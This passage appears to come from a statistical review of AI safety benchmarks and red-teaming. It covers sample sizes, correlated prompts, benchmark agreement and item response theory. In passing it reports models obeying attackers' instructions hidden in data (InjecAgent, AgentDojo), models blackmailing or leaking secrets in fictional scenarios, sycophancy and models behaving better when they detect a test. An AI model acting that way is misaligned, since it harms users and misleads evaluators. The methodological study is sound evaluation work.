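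The harm rates in the table are assumptions. Testers usually run the test because they don't know the real rate, so it is better to read the table's rates as thresholds. For example, a tester who could not accept a rate of 0.1% needs 2,995 clean prompts to keep the chance of passing a model with that rate below 5%.

The chance that a model is unsafe after passing can be much higher than that 5%. If 90 of 100 candidate models have a 1% harm rate and ten never fail, a test of 299 prompts will pass all ten good models and four or five of the bad ones, so nearly a third of the models that pass are bad. To use the result in a decision, the tester also needs the prior odds that a model is unsafe and a view of how bad each kind of mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs to cut the odds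 that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100.

A tester who doesn't want to choose two hypotheses can report an upper bound instead. If the judge flags none of the responses to 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the rate of flagged responses is 0.57%, or about one in 174, because a model with a higher rate would get this result less than 5% of the time. If the judge catches only half of the harmful responses, the bound on the true rate is about 1.15%. The bound also assumes that the prompts are a random sample from some larger population, but benchmark authors usually write or select them, and Kaur's own comparison suggests that two popular benchmarks look little like ordinary user requests.

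Comparing two models takes many more prompts than showing that one model's harm rate is below a given limit. On 520 prompts, models with harm rates of 1% and 0.5% would give about five and three harmful responses, and chance can easily hide or reverse such a small difference. In Kaur's simulations, a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts had a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference, and one with HarmBench's 400 text prompts had an 18.7% chance. An 80% chance requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. A benchmark can therefore have enough prompts to support the claim that a model's harm rate is below 1% but far too few to support the claim that a new version has halved it. Kaur treats the two sets of results as separate samples, so fewer prompts may be enough if both models are tested on the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones.

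In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi address much the same problem with a test of whether a model's success rate is below a chosen threshold. They found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support their negative findings. They also propose checking results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent.

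### When prompts resemble one another

All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent, but many benchmark prompts are variations on a smaller number of templates. If a model refuses a request for a phishing email to a bank's customers, its refusal of the same request about a different bank adds little information.

Survey statisticians adjust for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. If AdvBench consisted of 52 families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 274 independent ones. With families of 25, they would be equivalent to about 153.

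Kaur warns that this is an approximation for the variance of an average, and that it can mislead a tester who puts the smaller number into the formula for a clean result. In the example with families of ten, that shortcut gives a model with a 1% harm rate a 6.4% chance of a clean result. Under a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate, the chance is about 2.6%. Both are well above the 0.5% for independent prompts. In the extreme case where all ten prompts in a family always succeed or fail together, the chance is 59%.

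The effective sample size also depends on what the tester wants to know. In one experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations at the median and about 621 at the 95th percentile.

Kaur chose the correlation of 0.1 for illustration and did not estimate it from any safety benchmark. The actual correlation may be much lower in some data. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that correlation between judgments of the same prompt barely affected the precision of human preference results from Arena, where people vote between chatbot answers. Refusing harmful requests is a different task, but this finding is a good reason to measure the correlation in each test.

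### Four failures out of what?

The unit of analysis matters, for example, when interpreting Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. According to Kaur, the model card reports that Claude 2's response was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. If each prompt counts as one trial, the rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card does not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the four prompts produced between four harmful responses (0.24% of the total) and 20 (1.2%). The card mentions that for one of the four, the attack disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses, which suggests that results for the same prompt were correlated.

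A developer should report both the rate per response and the rate per prompt. Kaur argues that the rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses. That is right for someone who asks once, but the rate per prompt matters more when an attacker has five tries.

### One campaign is one trial

Unlike a benchmark, a red-team expert uses each reply to decide what to try next. If she sends 100 prompts and all fail, Kaur counts one failed trial, because each prompt depends on the earlier ones. A second trial must start again with a different tester or random seed and use no information from the first.

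One trial can still provide a lot of evidence. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. It then fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, so a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%.

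If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both safe and unsafe models, a failure provides no evidence about whether the model is safe. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five independent failures provide only 2.92 bits of evidence that the model is safe. So a high attack success rate doesn't make a red team's failure informative unless the team succeeds much less often against safe models.

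Kaur says these rates are illustrative and do not describe any real red team. To estimate the first rate, testers must run their campaigns against a *positive control*, a reference model known to be unsafe, and record how often they break it. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report this rate. The rate against safe models is harder to estimate, because testers first have to agree that some model is acceptably safe. If they can only put an upper limit on that rate, using the limit gives a cautious estimate of how much a clean result shows. A positive control will make a clean result look too informative if the target model behaves better when it detects a test and the control does not.

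Another weakness of the comparison with 4,400 prompts is that it works only if "unsafe" means the same thing in both tests. Kaur defines an unsafe model for the benchmark by the share of prompts that get harmful responses, but testers in a red-team campaign would more naturally define it as a model that a skilled attacker can break. A model that rarely fails on ordinary harmful requests could still have one weakness that an expert finds within an hour. Counting bits cannot show that a benchmark and a red team measure the same property, because the calculation assumes that they do.

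If a model passes a rerun of a private corpus of saved attacks, the result does not count as a failed campaign in this sense, because engineers may have trained the model on those attacks.

*How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that red-teaming can prove that a vulnerability exists but, as currently practised, can't give concrete assurances of safety or quantify the risk. Kaur is more optimistic about what red-teaming could do, but her argument mostly supports CSET's view of current practice, because nobody can calculate how much a failed campaign shows until testers report how often such campaigns succeed against safe and unsafe models.

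### Many attempts at a long task

If an AI agent gets many attempts at each step of a long task, the same clean record can support very different claims. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a test by Phuong and colleagues (2024), who had divided a task into four milestones and started the agent ten times from a prepared state at each. The agent failed all 40 runs.

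At 97.5% confidence, this record is compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at every milestone. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row to finish. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for only ten attempts.

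Even these limits assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed from the states it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones, which the test did not check. The calculation also fails if some hidden factor affects every attempt in a campaign. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of starting with a good plan, and it passes two milestones if it has one but fails both if it doesn't. Testing each milestone separately from a fresh start would show a 10% success rate. Multiplying the two rates suggests a 1% chance of passing both, but the true chance is 10%.

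Red-team campaigns can share hidden factors too. At Kaur's illustrative rates of 90% and 10%, three independent failed campaigns would divide the odds that the model is unsafe by 729. If the three teams know the same tricks and overlook the same weakness, their campaigns together could divide the odds by close to 9, about the same as a single campaign.

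## Whether safety benchmarks agree with one another

If two public safety benchmarks rank the same models in very different orders, no private red-team corpus can closely match both rankings. Researchers can measure how well public benchmarks agree without access to private prompts. The studies below used only public tests, so their findings apply to private corpora mostly by analogy.

Studies that compare safety benchmarks rely mainly on *Spearman's rank correlation*. A researcher ranks the models on each benchmark and correlates the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

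### Safety scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) correlated chat models' scores on each safety benchmark with a single score for general capability. The capability score combined the results of 26 models on twelve capability benchmarks, using the weighted sum that varied most across the models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation in the capability benchmark scores.

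Some benchmarks correlated very strongly with capability, including ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement (0.82), and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions (0.81). For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate with each other at about 0.82. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

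On other benchmarks, more capable models did worse. They were more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated the answer the user seemed to want (a correlation of −0.67), and they scored worse on MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and harmful choices in text adventure games (−0.50). Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge track capability more than tests of behaviour do, but they advise measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability instead of relying on this distinction. They also say that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good; a test that returned random numbers would have a correlation near zero.

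A high correlation with capability is weaker evidence against a benchmark than the word "safetywashing" suggests. Recognising a moral problem takes knowledge, so more capable models may really be better at it. The correlation doesn't show whether a benchmark measures capability instead of safety or measures a safety property that improves with capability. Still, developers can't rely on such a score to claim progress on safety beyond what a larger model would bring anyway.

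### Benchmarks with the same label

Desai and colleagues asked more broadly whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing agree. They ran 56 public benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety, on 53 models from 31 families. They labeled each benchmark with a concept, such as "reasoning", "refusal" or "bias", based on what its makers said it measured. They could then check whether benchmarks with the same label gave similar results (convergent evidence) and whether benchmarks with different labels gave different ones (discriminant evidence).

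They first dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they could not trust. Four were saturated. On the other four, a model's rank depended too much on whether it followed the required answer format. One of these was bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions with instructions to reply in a single word. But the correct answers to 52 of the 1,000 questions were two words long, such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

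Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, the average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. Many pairs of refusal benchmarks had correlations near or below zero, as did many pairs of bias benchmarks and of "safety detection" benchmarks, which test whether a model can recognise unsafe text. The gap between capability and safety was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones.

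Desai and colleagues also compared results on single items, for the 37 benchmarks with pass-or-fail scoring. They used the simplest form of item response theory, in which the probability that an AI model passes an item is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's position on a hidden trait and b is the item's difficulty. If θ equals b, the chance of passing is 50%, and if θ is one unit higher, it is 73%.

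For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them in two ways. The first used a single θ for each AI model across both benchmarks, and the second used a separate θ for each model on each benchmark. If the two benchmarks measure the same trait, using separate θs should hardly improve the predictions. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

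Separate traits raised AUC by 0.012 on average for capability benchmarks with the same label and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label. These gains are small partly because both ways of predicting use item difficulty, which probably accounts for much of the AUC by itself. The comparison between them matters more than their size. The results for particular labels were as follows:

| Pair of benchmarks | Mean gain in AUC from separate traits |
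|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks seem to measure much the same thing, since a single trait predicts results on one of each about as well as it predicts results on two reasoning benchmarks. The confidence intervals around all these gains are very narrow, but they come from resampling the benchmark items, not the AI models, so they don't show how much the results would change with other models.

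Safety benchmarks may disagree partly because one label can cover tests of different properties. "Unsafe behaviour", for example, covers both a test of sycophancy and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. There is little reason to expect sycophancy to be related to knowledge of these subjects. A WMDP score is also ambiguous on its own, because a model can look safe either by lacking dangerous knowledge or by declining to share it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer.

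### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal benchmarks may partly measure a general reluctance to answer. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. The average correlation between scores on refusal benchmarks and scores for answering harmless requests was −0.42. Using a different language model as the judge for four of the benchmarks changed this only slightly, to −0.48.

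They treat this as a success for the over-refusal benchmarks, which are meant to catch a fault that refusal benchmarks miss. The high value in the last row of the table seems to support this view, since it suggests that refusal and over-refusal need separate traits, but a single trait could produce the same result. If models differed only in how cautious they are, the cautious ones would pass the harmful items and fail the harmless ones. The shared-trait model can't represent a trait that helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other, because it assumes that a higher θ makes a pass more likely on every item. Desai and colleagues reversed the scoring of the privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason when they compared them with capability benchmarks, but they mention no such reversal for over-refusal.

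A correlation of −0.42 is also far from −1, so caution is probably only part of what refusal benchmarks measure. The correlation was weaker among newer models (−0.30) than older ones (−0.51), perhaps because developers have got better at training models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A refusal score is hard to interpret without an over-refusal score for the same model version.

### The effect of format

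Campbell and Fiske warned that tests can agree because they share a method. Desai and colleagues looked for this effect among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by *score format*: multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference exactly, and free answers that a language model grades. They then estimated how much a shared format and a shared concept each raised the correlation between two benchmarks. Format had about twice the effect of concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

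This comparison can't cleanly separate the effect of format from the effect of concept. According to the paper's list of scoring methods, the only benchmarks in the comparison graded by a language model were refusal benchmarks, so being graded by a language model is nearly the same as testing refusal. The other group consists almost entirely of reasoning and comprehension benchmarks, which would correlate with one another anyway because both depend on general ability. An effect of 0.526 could therefore appear even if grading by a language model made no difference to the scores.

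Their results on bias are better evidence that scores depend on the method of measurement. Some benchmarks score gender bias and racial bias separately. On average, the correlation between two scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the correlation between two scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. If the scores measured two distinct biases, the gender score from one benchmark should agree best with the gender scores from others. A real link between gender and racial bias in models could explain the agreement within a benchmark, but not why different measures of gender bias agree so poorly.

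SG-Bench tests refusal both with free answers to jailbreak prompts and with multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice version ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests. Picking the safe option from a list is a different task from declining a request, even when the topic is the same.

### A bias test that tracks reasoning

Developers often report results on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

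Desai and colleagues found that the average absolute correlation of BBQ's accuracy score was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by a similar margin. As a check, Desai and colleagues applied the same test to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, which correlated much more strongly with its own group than with any capability group.

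The check was easy because over-refusal benchmarks agree well with one another. Bias benchmarks don't agree well, so one that depends partly on reasoning could look misplaced among them. The result is therefore stronger evidence that BBQ accuracy depends on reasoning than that it doesn't measure bias at all. This dependence is still a serious problem for a developer who relies on BBQ accuracy alone. It was the only bias score from the 56 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 or Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

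The older study, by Ren and colleagues, found something similar in one half of BBQ. The correlation with capability was 0.77 for the half in which the passage contains the answer and −0.37 for the half in which the passage leaves it open. BBQ includes the first half as a comparison for the second, but Google DeepMind and other developers have reported scores on the first half as a separate safety result.

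Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts. This supports the main claim of *Safetywashing*, but the average difference was only 0.04, ignoring the signs of the correlations. The refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, which are the public tests most like red-teaming, did not fit the pattern, so the paper's warning applies least to them.

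### Safety benchmarks for agents

An *agent* is a system in which a model uses tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out tasks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety score in place of another. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models. In R-Judge, the model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. In the other three, the model acts as the agent. AgentHarm gives it harmful tasks, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether it obeys an attacker's instructions hidden in the data it reads. Only five models have AgentDojo results, but 18 have results on all of the other three.

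Those three benchmarks ranked the 18 models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm (0.89 out of 1). On R-Judge, however, it labelled only 4% of the safe records as safe, the worst result of any model. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect a lack of skill, because the benchmark scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. HarmBench, by contrast, counts a keylogger full of bugs as a successful attack.

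Recognising danger in someone else's actions, resisting hidden instructions and declining harmful tasks are different behaviours, so Wang and colleagues do not conclude from the disagreement that any of the benchmarks is invalid. But anyone who used one of these benchmarks as the sole measure of an agent's safety would have chosen a different agent with another.

R-Judge's headline metric, F1, is flawed because a program can score fairly well by labelling every record unsafe. F1 combines *precision* (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and *recall* (the share of unsafe records that the model catches) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labelled them all unsafe would have a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe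 from unsafe records to some degree. If 80% of the records were unsafe, the same program's F1 would be 0.89. Its *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to accuracy on safe and unsafe records, would be 0.5 in both cases.

How closely R-Judge seems to follow capability also depends on the metric. Its correlation with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, was 0.71 for balanced accuracy but only 0.16 for *specificity*, the share of safe records that the model labels safe. Asking whether R-Judge measures capability therefore makes little sense without specifying which score.

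### What seven models can show

Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm across 18 models. Early in the project, when they had results for seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between the two.

Chance can easily produce such results when few models are compared. If two rankings are unrelated, the standard deviation of their Spearman correlation is 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models. That is 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.14 for 53. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about as many as unrelated rankings would produce.

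The correlation of +0.02 for 18 models is also imprecise. If the models were independent draws from a larger population, it would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.45 to +0.48. But the models are not independent, because those from one developer often share training data and safety methods. Leaving out one developer at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39. The result shows that the two benchmarks can rank models very differently, but it does not establish that the true correlation is zero.

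Correlations with capability also change with the models tested. R-Judge's specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85 on the first nine models, but at 0.16 on 20. In fictional scenarios, more capable models were more willing to blackmail someone or leak secrets. The correlation between capability and safety was −0.44 on 21 models, but shrank to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the set to 40. That change could be chance. These results qualify *Safetywashing* by showing that a benchmark's correlation with capability depends on the models and metric used to calculate it. *Safetywashing* tested 26 chat models, all from 2024 or earlier, so it can't establish how its benchmarks behave today.

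### Two tests of harmful compliance

Wang and colleagues found the strongest agreement between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test, in which they put 50 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public prompt set, into each of three published jailbreak templates. After they removed the part of each ranking that general knowledge could predict, the correlation between the remaining parts was +0.72 across 19 models.

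This is convergent evidence, since both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, one through actions and the other through text. There is also some discriminant evidence. After the same adjustment, AgentHarm had little correlation with the blackmail and leaking scenarios (+0.13) or with success on ordinary customer-service tasks (−0.23). It was also unrelated to over-refusal on 17 models, which makes it less likely that a general reluctance to answer produced the +0.72 correlation. With so few models, any of these weak correlations could still be moderate in truth.

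The +0.72 correlation is uncertain. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers instead of single models, the 95% interval ran from +0.17 to +0.97, so the true relationship could be anything from weak to almost perfect. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would fall to +0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to +0.90. The analysis was also exploratory, and this was the only clear association among the nine examined. The two tests probably measure something in common, but these results don't show that one can replace the other.

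### An earlier check on twelve models

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, had already compared four agent benchmarks on twelve more recent models. They used AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to reach a performance target. These are some of their results, with higher numbers meaning less safe:

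| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Li and colleagues measured overall agreement among the four benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average, so there was no sign of agreement. They consider this consistent with the four benchmarks measuring independent dimensions of safety.

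Their data support that reading less well than the statistic suggests. On InjecAgent, ten of the eleven models had an attack success rate of zero, and the other, Grok 4.20, failed one of 50 cases. With nearly every model tied, the results can't show whether InjecAgent ranks models the way other benchmarks do. InjecAgent did separate the older models that Wang and colleagues tested, whose scores for resisting attacks ran from about 0.17 to 0.99, so it may have become too easy. On AgentHarm, ten of the eleven models scored between 0.04 and 0.20 on only 50 tasks, and even the confidence intervals of the lowest and highest of these ten overlap, so much of their order could be noise. Of the six pairs of benchmarks, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench had the clearest relationship, and their rankings tended to be opposite. The p-value of 0.016 was not significant after correction for six comparisons.

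Noise does not explain the largest reversals. Grok 4.20 was far less safe than Claude Opus 4.6 on AgentHarm and far safer on AgentDojo, with confidence intervals far apart on both. Li and colleagues think the most capable agents do badly on AgentDojo because they follow all instructions, including the attacker's. They argue the scores of 1.00 reflect real vulnerability because four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces ranked the models similarly. But a fault in the set-up or scoring could affect every workplace in the same way, so this agreement is evidence that the scores are reliable, but not that they are valid.

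### What a low correlation can mean

Noise and small panels explain some of these low correlations but not all. Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items in half, compared the model rankings from the two halves, and estimated reliabilities of at least 0.96 for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The choice of items therefore can't account for the disagreement between these benchmarks. They ran each model only once, though, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. Desai and colleagues found that the safety benchmarks they tested disagreed across 53 models, and the pattern held in both the older and the newer half of the panel, so a shortage of models is unlikely to explain their result.

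The other explanations are harder to tell apart. Two benchmarks with the same label may measure different constructs, one of them may be invalid, or both may be composites that cover different harms. Any of these could produce a correlation near zero. The clearest evidence that a particular score was faulty came from examining the benchmark itself, such as calculating what a program that always answers "unsafe" would score on R-Judge, or noticing that a model can fail a BBQ item through poor reasoning alone.

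For most of the safety labels, different constructs and composites seem more likely explanations than widespread invalidity. "Bias" and "unsafe behaviour" each cover tasks whose scores nobody would expect to correlate, and Desai and colleagues say that many safety concepts may have several dimensions. Their test of hidden traits also assumes that each benchmark measures a single dimension, which is doubtful for HarmBench. One score can't replace another under any of the three explanations, so a buyer considering a substitute doesn't need to know which is correct. Someone improving a benchmark does, because an invalid test needs fixing, while a composite may only need separate scores for its parts.

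### What carries over to a private corpus

A private corpus of jailbreaks is more like the StrongREJECT test than like R-Judge or BBQ, so it might agree moderately well with a public benchmark of harmful compliance. But the two will usually differ in who wrote the prompts, how many turns the attacker gets and who judges the answers. The bias results suggest that such differences in method can greatly reduce agreement between two tests of the same thing. A developer may also have trained its models on the public prompts, the private ones or both, and none of these studies can show how that affects the correlation.

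Developers who want to check their own corpus against a benchmark can often run only their own models. Seven successive versions from one company make a worse panel than the seven models that produced the false trade-off, because the versions are related and later ones usually improve on many tests at once. A matched study would need models from many developers.

The public results limit what such a study could find. If two benchmarks correlate at r on a set of models, no third test can correlate with both at more than √((1 + r)/2) on the same models. AgentHarm and InjecAgent correlated at −0.33 on the 19 models that Wang and colleagues ran on both, so no private corpus could correlate with both at more than 0.58 on those models. If it correlated with AgentHarm at 0.9, its correlation with InjecAgent could be at most 0.11.

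## Whether one benchmark measures one thing

If a benchmark combines several properties in one score, results on a private corpus could agree with one part of the score and not another. Researchers can look for such a mixture, mainly with item response theory, in any benchmark that publishes its results for each prompt.

### Two items on one scale

The simplest version of the theory is the Rasch model, whose formula Desai and colleagues used to compare benchmarks. Under it, an AI's chance of passing an item depends only on θ − b, the AI's ability minus the item's difficulty. On a test of harmful requests, passing usually means refusing, so "ability" there means a tendency to refuse.

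Suppose a test has two items, a request for a phishing email with difficulty −1 and a request for the full lyrics of a recent song with difficulty 1. An AI model with θ = 0 refuses the email 73% of the time and the lyrics 27% of the time. A model with θ = 1 refuses the email 88% of the time and the lyrics 50%.

The formula also predicts which request an AI model is more likely to refuse when it refuses only one of the two. At θ = 0, the chance of refusing only the email is 53% and the chance of refusing only the lyrics is 7%. At θ = 1, the chances are 44% and 6%. The ratio is about 7.4 to 1 in both cases, because θ cancels out and leaves e². The ratio should therefore be the same in any group of AI models, however cautious they are. If one developer's models mostly refused only the email and another's mostly refused only the lyrics, no single scale could fit both groups.

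The two-parameter model (2PL) multiplies θ − b by the item's *discrimination*, which sets how sharply the item separates strong AI models from weak ones. With a discrimination of 2, an AI model one unit above the item's difficulty passes 88% of the time instead of 73%. The three-parameter model (3PL) also gives each item a minimum chance of a pass, which allows for guessing in exams and might allow for a lenient judge in a safety test. Multidimensional versions give each AI model several abilities, such as one for ordinary harmful requests and one for copyright.

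### Datasets that nearly every model passes

Stewart and colleagues used these methods to audit whether HELM Safety's scores measure one tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of its datasets seemed to test that tendency, but three were saturated, with mean pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94. An item that every AI model passes can't show whether it measures the same thing as another item, so Stewart and colleagues could analyse only HarmBench, which had a pass rate of 0.67.

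In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about saturated tests. On Anthropic's red-team dataset, 67 of 77 AI models scored above 0.95, but the fitted abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, which they interpret as a finer ranking of the safest models. The dataset has 1,000 items, so scores of 0.957 and 0.999 correspond to 43 failures and one. That difference is large, but the raw scores already show it. If one AI model fails five items and another fails one, the difference could easily be chance, and fitting a statistical model can't add information that the responses don't contain.

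Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on both its prompts and the AI models tested. The same prompts might still separate weaker models. If a developer correlated scores on a saturated benchmark with scores on a private corpus, the correlation could be close to zero even if both measured the same property.

### One dimension or three

The audit covered 81 of the 87 AI models on the leaderboard, leaving out six with incomplete data. It included 398 of HarmBench's 400 text items: 199 direct requests, 99 contextual requests with a longer background text, and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

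Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted each statistical model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They did this five times. They scored the predictions by *log-loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fitted model gave to the observed response. Lower scores are better. Always predicting 50% would score 0.693, and always predicting the overall pass rate of 67% would score about 0.634.

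The last column below converts each log-loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the fit gave to the actual result.

| Items | Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 398 | One dimension (3PL) | 0.322 | 72% |
| All 398 | Three dimensions, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| All 398 | Seven dimensions, by subject | 0.255 | 77% |
| Without copyright | One dimension (2PL) | 0.293 | 75% |
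| Without copyright | Two dimensions, direct and contextual | 0.278 | 76% |

The three-dimensional model beat the one-dimensional model in all five rounds, by 0.060 to 0.067. The seven-dimensional model, which uses HarmBench's own subject categories, was hardly better than the three-dimensional one. When Stewart and colleagues estimated the dimensions from the data, every number of dimensions from two to ten gave a log-loss of about 0.28. These results are evidence against a single dimension, but they don't show how many there are.

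The audit also reports a log-loss of 0.470 for a one-dimensional 2PL, which would make the advantage of three dimensions look more than three times as large. That number probably comes from a failed fit. The Rasch model is a 2PL in which all items have the same discrimination, so a well-fitted 2PL should match the training data at least as well. Here it matched them much worse, and it also predicted the hidden responses far worse than the Rasch model, which had a log-loss of 0.330. The fair comparison is between 0.258 and either 0.322 or 0.330.

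Such failures are a known risk. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data the standard methods were designed for. An exam may have thousands of pupils and a few dozen questions, whereas the audit had 81 AI models and nearly 400 items.

### How much is due to copyright

The three abilities are related to different degrees. Across the 81 AI models, refusing direct requests correlates at 0.785 with refusing contextual ones. The copyright ability correlates less strongly with both, at 0.451 with direct requests and 0.603 with contextual ones.

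Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright differs because reproducing protected text depends mostly on what an AI model has memorised. A model that hasn't memorised a book can't recite it, even if it doesn't refuse the request. This explanation is plausible, though they don't test it. If it is right, the copyright items partly measure memorisation as well as refusal.

Without the copyright items, the gain from a second dimension falls to about 0.015, less than a quarter of the gain from three dimensions on the full set. The gain still appeared in all five rounds, but some of it may come from a poor one-dimensional fit. The one-dimensional model was a 2PL, the kind that apparently failed on the full set, and the audit reports no Rasch or 3PL fit without the copyright items.

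An extra dimension is not necessarily a second kind of safety. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists formatting artefacts and contaminated training data among the irrelevant influences this kind of analysis can reveal. The contextual items come with long background texts, so an AI model's skill at using those texts could affect its answers. Stewart and colleagues accept that the result without copyright does not establish two distinct constructs.

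The method doesn't always find several dimensions. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analysed 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, and found that a single factor for general reasoning dominated. The study included only 29 AI models, so it could have missed small differences between subjects.

### The same ability, different answers

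A maths problem about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who have never watched cricket than for classmates who have, even if they are equally good at maths. This is called *differential item functioning*: people of equal ability have different chances of passing an item depending on which group they belong to.

Stewart and colleagues looked for it by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands of estimated refusal ability and, for each item, compared the two developers' odds of passing within each band. They also simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference, and set the cutoff so that only 5% of the simulations had any item above it.

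With a single refusal score, 13 of the 398 items exceeded the cutoff. With separate scores for direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one did. A second method, which did not sort the models into bands, found 17 items with the single score and two with the separate scores.

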